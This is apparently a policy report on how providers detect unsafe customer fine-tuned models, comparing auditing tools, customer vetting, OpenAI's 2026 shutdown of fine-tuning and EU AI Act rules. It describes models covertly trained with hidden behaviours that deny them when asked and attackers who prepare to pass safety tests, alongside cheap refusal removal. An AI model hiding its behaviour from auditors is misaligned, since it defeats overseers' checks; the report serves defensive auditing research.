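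To make fine-tuned models easier to audit, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first trained hundreds of models to each have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or always recommending the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter across these models so that each one reported its habit when asked. A provider can attach the same adapter to a new model built on the same base and ask what is unusual about its behaviour.

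The method was tested on nine models trained by covert attacks, none of which resembled the models used to train the adapter. A separate step condensed each model's reports into five guesses about its behaviour. The correct behaviour was among the five in 57.8 percent of runs, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models.

That figure can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2 percent, although the two are close. The agent's rate was measured at a stated false positive rate. The adapter was allowed five guesses, and every model it was tested on had something to find. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that its false positive rate is high. When a model lacked the habits the adapter had learned to report, the adapter tended to report them anyway. Its reports could give an auditor useful leads, but a provider couldn't block a customer's model based on those reports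 alone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them when asked. An investigating agent with the introspection adapter identified 59 percent of these behaviours, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, so a good average may not carry over to a new attack. Since every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can be used to compare tools but not to measure how often they would wrongly flag an honest customer's model.

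*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers the case where the auditor can query the original and fine-tuned models but cannot see the training data. The auditor starts with a list of tasks that someone might have tampered with and looks for the affected one by comparing the probabilities the two models give to possible next words. This could suit an outside auditor when the provider won't share customers' files. The method assumes that the affected task is on the list, a weakness it shares with any test that covers only the subjects its designers thought of.

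### What the tests are good for

Defenders of testing can accept that a determined attacker will sometimes get through, because most customers who end up with an unsafe model may not have wanted one. The company with the school app is not trying to evade anything, and if its model has lost most of its refusals, even a short test will show it. A short test will also catch someone who uploads a file of harmful examples without preparing for a test. The evidence supports this part of their reply well, except for emergent misalignment, which a careless mistake can also cause and a refusal test may miss.

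The defenders also argue that tests make misuse harder. Without a test, an attack needed only 10 examples and less than 20 cents. With one, the customer needs a more elaborate attack and risks losing the account. How much this helps depends on what the provider does after a detection. If each attempt has an independent 56.2 percent chance of detection, an attacker has a 44 percent chance of getting a model through on the first attempt and an 82 percent chance within three. The attacker can keep trying if the provider only rejects the job, but the chance stays near 44 percent if the provider closes the account after a confirmed detection and can recognise the same customer under a new name.

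Monitoring in use can catch some of what the tests miss, because it covers the requests that customers actually send. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions on political persuasion. No test before release could have detected this pattern of requests, although in this case the requests came from safety researchers.

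In the hypothetical service, if monitoring caught half of the nine harmful models that the auditing agent missed, the total caught would rise from 11 to about 15 or 16. This estimate assumes the two checks fail independently. A customer who trained a model to look safe in a test may also have made its harmful answers hard for a monitor to recognise, which would lower the combined rate. Egler and colleagues left monitoring out of their study, so their results don't show how much it would add.

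A provider could settle most of this with a trial on its own service, using far more honest jobs than the five in the auditing study. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 different honest jobs without a false alarm would put the false positive rate below about 1 percent. The harmful jobs should include openly harmful files, ordinary data that weakens refusals, narrow bad advice, and attacks by outside testers who know how the test works. The provider should report a separate detection rate for each type. It should also monitor a sample of the models that passed, for several months, to see how many prove harmful in use.

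The most informative result would be the detection rate for testers who know the procedure. If it stayed near 90 percent with few false alarms, a provider could reasonably rely on testing against malicious customers too. If it fell towards the 19 percent that the standard benchmark achieved alone, testing would still be worthwhile for honest customers, but most models from malicious customers would pass.

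## Closing access, vetting customers and requiring tests by law

Safety tests catch careless customers far more reliably than customers who have trained a model to pass them. A provider that finds the remaining risk too high can close its fine-tuning service or admit only customers it has vetted. Governments could instead leave the services open and require a safety test of every fine-tuned model. An objection to both policies is that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and train it without a provider's permission.

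### OpenAI's wind-down

In August 2024, developers on every paid tier could fine-tune GPT-4o, and the company promised to keep expanding its customisation options, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Less than two years later it began to close the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting.
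- On 2 July 2026, it ended new jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will end new jobs for all remaining customers.

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which for most customers will be soon. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every model that customers have trained from them. A model trained just before the deadline for new fine-tuning jobs would last little more than a week. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave three months' notice for these models and did not state a reason.

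OpenAI did give commercial and technical reasons for ending fine-tuning itself, but did not present the closure as a safety measure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting had become "cheaper and faster", so fewer uses required fine-tuning. Some customers suspected other motives. One wondered in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, whether the company wanted to save money, and another thought, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that it was short of computing capacity, but neither offered evidence.

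*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) disputes the idea that better models remove the need for customisation. Large AI companies increasingly train their models to work inside their own harnesses, the software that gives a model instructions and tools. Models trained this way may be harder to adapt to other software, which would make customers need fine-tuning more.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, closing a service does have one advantage as a safeguard: no amount of preparation by a customer can defeat it on that service. The drawback is that it turns everyone away. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 jobs a month, closure has a detection rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 100 percent. It is worthwhile if

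h × H > n × B

Here h is the number of harmful jobs that other safeguards would miss, H is the average harm per such job, n is the number of harmless jobs that would otherwise go ahead, and B is how much more each harmless job is worth to the customer than the next-best alternative.

If the auditing agent catches 11 of the 20 harmful jobs and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, it lets through 9 harmful jobs (h) and 9,880 harmless ones (n). Closing access then makes sense only if a missed harmful job does at least about 1,100 times as much damage as a harmless job does good. That is implausible for a model that writes insults but quite possible for one that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, so the case for closing access is strongest for the most capable models.

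### The services that remain

Microsoft now has the broadest fine-tuning offer among the large providers. In mid-2026, it listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and the reasoning model o4-mini. It also offered four open-weight models in preview, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Some fine-tuned models will stay available longer on Azure than at OpenAI. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that deployments of fine-tuned GPT-4o will end on 31 March 2027. Customers will be able to use fine-tuned models from the GPT-4.1 family for a year after training stops. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o, so only existing customers can still train it.

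Sawers notes that Google offers enterprise customers fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, and that Amazon offers them fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock platform. Amazon also offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, instead trains open-weight models and lets customers download the result. It opened in October 2025 with a waiting list, which the company dropped that December.

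Crusoe, a cloud company, launched a similar service in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), a customer picks an open-weight model, uploads a dataset and starts the job in a few clicks. Crusoe then returns the trained weights, which the customer can run anywhere.

| Service | Models | Who can start a job | Customer gets the weights |
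|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families | recent users of fine-tuned models, until 6 January 2027 | no |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Azure customers (existing ones only for GPT-4o) | no |
| Microsoft, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | customers with an invitation | no |
| Google | Gemini | enterprise customers | no |
| Amazon | Claude, Nova | enterprise customers | no |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | open-weight models | anyone who signs up | yes |
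| Crusoe | open-weight models | Crusoe's cloud customers | yes |

The last column matters for every safeguard discussed so far, because a provider that hands over the weights can test the model first but cannot stop the customer from retraining it elsewhere.

### Vetting customers

GPT-5 is the clearest case of restricted access. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes fine-tuning of the model as invitation-only and directs interested customers to their Microsoft account team. Microsoft had already vetted customers for ordinary use of GPT-5 models in October 2025, when it required them to register and granted access according to its own eligibility criteria.

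Safety is a good reason to check these customers more carefully, though Microsoft doesn't give it as its reason. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the trained model's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training examples end with the user's question, so the file doesn't have to contain the answers the model will learn to give. A provider that screens only the file therefore learns less about the finished model than it would from screening the file for a supervised job, and would need to examine the grader too.

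Microsoft's ordinary fine-tuning service has a weaker control. A Foundry User can train a model, but only a Foundry Owner can deploy it. This could stop one careless employee from releasing an unsafe model, but not a customer who means harm, because customers assign these roles themselves.

Vetting and safety tests tend to catch different customers. Suppose again that 15 of the 20 harmful jobs come from honest customers with contaminated files and five from malicious customers, and that vetting turns away four of the five malicious customers and 5 percent of the honest ones (both rates are invented). Vetting would then stop four malicious jobs and about 500 harmless ones, but about 14 of the 15 contaminated files would still go through. An ordinary safety test should catch nearly all of those, provided the models trained on them had openly stopped refusing harmful requests.

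The auditing agent alone would miss about two of the five malicious jobs. Adding vetting would reduce that to fewer than one, if the two checks fail independently. The provider would turn away about 500 harmless jobs a month to stop one or two more malicious ones. That trade-off seems poor for GPT-4.1 but might be worthwhile for a model that could do great damage. A provider could improve it by letting honest customers appeal or by starting them on a weaker model.

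OpenAI's restrictions of May and July 2026 work like very crude vetting. A customer's only credential is past use of the service, which is weak evidence of good intentions. The restrictions stop someone from training on 10 harmful examples through a new account, but they also keep out every honest customer who arrived too late.

### Making the test compulsory

Someone who wants to keep the services open can argue that the law should require safety tests rather than leave them to each provider's goodwill. OpenAI and Microsoft already test fine-tuned models, but a test costs money and sometimes blocks an honest customer, who may then move to a provider that doesn't test. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of not testing. It could also require companies to publish their tests' error rates, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft does in its guides.

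Henderson and colleagues give part of the case for regulation. OpenAI had argued that its models were not high-risk as long as the provider prohibited high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions. That argument is much weaker if customers can remove the model's refusals for 20 cents. Henderson and colleagues urge policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use it after customisation, on sharing information and on reducing risk. They also want developers to invest more in preventing the damage. These recommendations are compatible with a compulsory test but would not create one by themselves.

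The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Hardly any fine-tuning job comes near that. The computation for training a language model is roughly

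C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Full-weight fine-tuning involves the same number of parameters as the original training, so the comparison of computation depends on the number of tokens. To reach the cutoff, a customer would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the cutoff is about 5 trillion. A customer who trains for three epochs on 2,000 logged conversations of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that. If the customer can't find out how much computation the original training took, the Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is also far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job requires.

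The compute criterion may be reasonable for deciding who has in effect built a new model, but it is almost useless for finding models that have lost their refusals. Qi and colleagues needed only 10 examples and five weight updates to remove them. A minimum-sample threshold at least flags the small jobs used in many published attacks, which a compute criterion exempts.

Even a customer who crossed the threshold would not always have to run a safety test. The basic duties of a provider of a general-purpose model concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and for a modified model they cover only the modification. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not require a separate test of each model that a customer trains,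 though a regulator could reasonably expect a provider of a model with systemic risk to consider what its fine-tuning service makes possible.

Its rules for high-risk uses will require tests because of how a system is used. Once they take effect, a company whose school app marks pupils' work will have to test the system, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model. A company whose app only chats with pupils about their homework may have no such duty, even if its model no longer refuses most of the requests it used to refuse.

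A rule that required only "a safety test" might achieve very little, because a provider could comply by running a standard benchmark, which missed most of the harmful models in the auditing study. A better rule would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate on a collection of fine-tuning jobs that an independent body keeps private and regularly replaces. Providers could then choose their own methods. The independent body would need money and skilled staff, and its collection would have to include many kinds of legitimate job, or the rule would encourage providers to block unusual customers.

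### The open-weight objection

Restrictions on hosted models may send malicious customers to open-weight ones, which they can train on rented computers with no file screening, no test before release and nobody monitoring the requests. Henderson and colleagues found refusals just as easy and cheap to remove from an open model as from a closed one, so ending hosted fine-tuning would still leave malicious customers an equally easy alternative.

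The objection changes the calculation for closure. If a share s of malicious customers could do the same harm with an open-weight model, closure prevents only the rest:

h × (1 − s) × H > n × B

With nine missed harmful jobs and s = 0.9, the harm from each missed job would have to be about 11,000 times the value of a harmless job, instead of 1,100 times. Open-weight models also reduce B, because honest customers can switch to them too, though a small firm may find switching expensive.

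Defenders of restrictions reply that the best hosted models are more capable than open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best models. A malicious customer who could fine-tune a provider's newest model on the day of release would therefore gain roughly four months over someone who waited for an open equivalent. If the provider restricted fine-tuning, software companies could use that time to repair the weaknesses the new model can find. Four months is much less useful against dangers that take years to prepare for, such as those that call for new vaccines or laboratory controls.

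A provider can renew the protection by restricting each new model as it appears. The most dangerous abilities at any given time would then be available only with the provider's safeguards. But open models' average lag in general ability may not apply to a particular skill, and a single strong open release could suddenly close the gap in a dangerous area.

The larger difficulty is that fine-tuning services mostly don't offer the newest models. The version of GPT-4.1 that customers can train dates from April 2025. If open-weight models lag by four months, they would have matched it by about August 2025, nine months before OpenAI started to close its service. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so they would have matched it around December. Microsoft made GPT-5 fine-tuning generally available to invited customers about five months later, in May 2026.

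The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting fine-tuning of frontier models than for restricting it on the models OpenAI has let people train. Someone who wants the most capable model they can freely modify would probably do better with a recent open-weight model than with GPT-4.1. Running a large open model used to take more skill than using an API, but services such as Tinker and Crusoe's have removed much of that difficulty.

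The objection is weaker against compulsory tests, because many unsafe models come from customers who never wanted one. The company with the school app will not switch to an open-weight model to escape a safety test that helps it. But if its provider closes its service, the company may have to switch, and then nobody will require a test. Closing hosted services could therefore increase the number of accidentally unsafe models in use.

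### What researchers and small firms lose

Much of the evidence about fine-tuning came from outside researchers who trained models on OpenAI's service. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4, and Egler and colleagues trained the 13 models for their auditing study. Since May 2026, outside research groups that had never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI have been unable to do so. No one can repeat the early experiments exactly either, because OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers can still study open-weight models, but they can't learn from them how well a commercial provider's screening and tests work.

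A provider could avoid much of this loss by keeping a small programme for outside researchers. The provider would know who they were and could keep their models in an isolated environment. Their results would also help it decide whether it was safe to reopen access more widely.

How much small firms lose when access to fine-tuning closes depends on how well prompting can replace it. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning lets a customer teach the model from more examples than fit in one request and keep sensitive data out of every prompt. OpenAI also says that shorter prompts save money at scale and that a small, cheap model can learn to excel at a single task.

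Some customers say prompting is not enough. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters reports that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality. Another fears losing accuracy in a specialised profession. Like complaints about failed safety tests, such posts cannot show how many customers are affected.

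Other practitioners think most firms will manage without hosted fine-tuning. Sawers reports that Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, told his followers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize says a few firms with specialist teams train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the software around the model. If he is right, closing access does little harm to most developers but widens the gap between firms that can afford their own training teams and firms that relied on a hosted service.

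Invitation-only access also favours large firms, since a one-person company is less likely to have a Microsoft account team to contact. A provider could instead review each customer by hand, including small ones, and publish its criteria. This may be practical on Azure, where davevoutila says hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### Evidence that would decide the policy

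The most useful experiment would have approved testers fine-tune a provider's newest hosted model and the best open-weight model on the same data, then compare under controlled conditions how much each helps with dangerous tasks. If the hosted model helped no more than the open one, closing access to it would mainly hurt honest customers. If it helped much more, the provider would have good reason to restrict it until open models caught up or the provider's tests could reliably catch prepared attackers.

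Researchers could also use OpenAI's closure to learn where honest customers go. They could survey organisations that lost access in May and July 2026, ask what they use now, and test the replacement models of those willing to take part. If most returned to prompting an unmodified model, closure would have made their products safer with only modest drawbacks. If many now run open-weight models that nobody has tested, closure would have made their products less safe, and a legal duty that applied only to hosted services would not cover those products.
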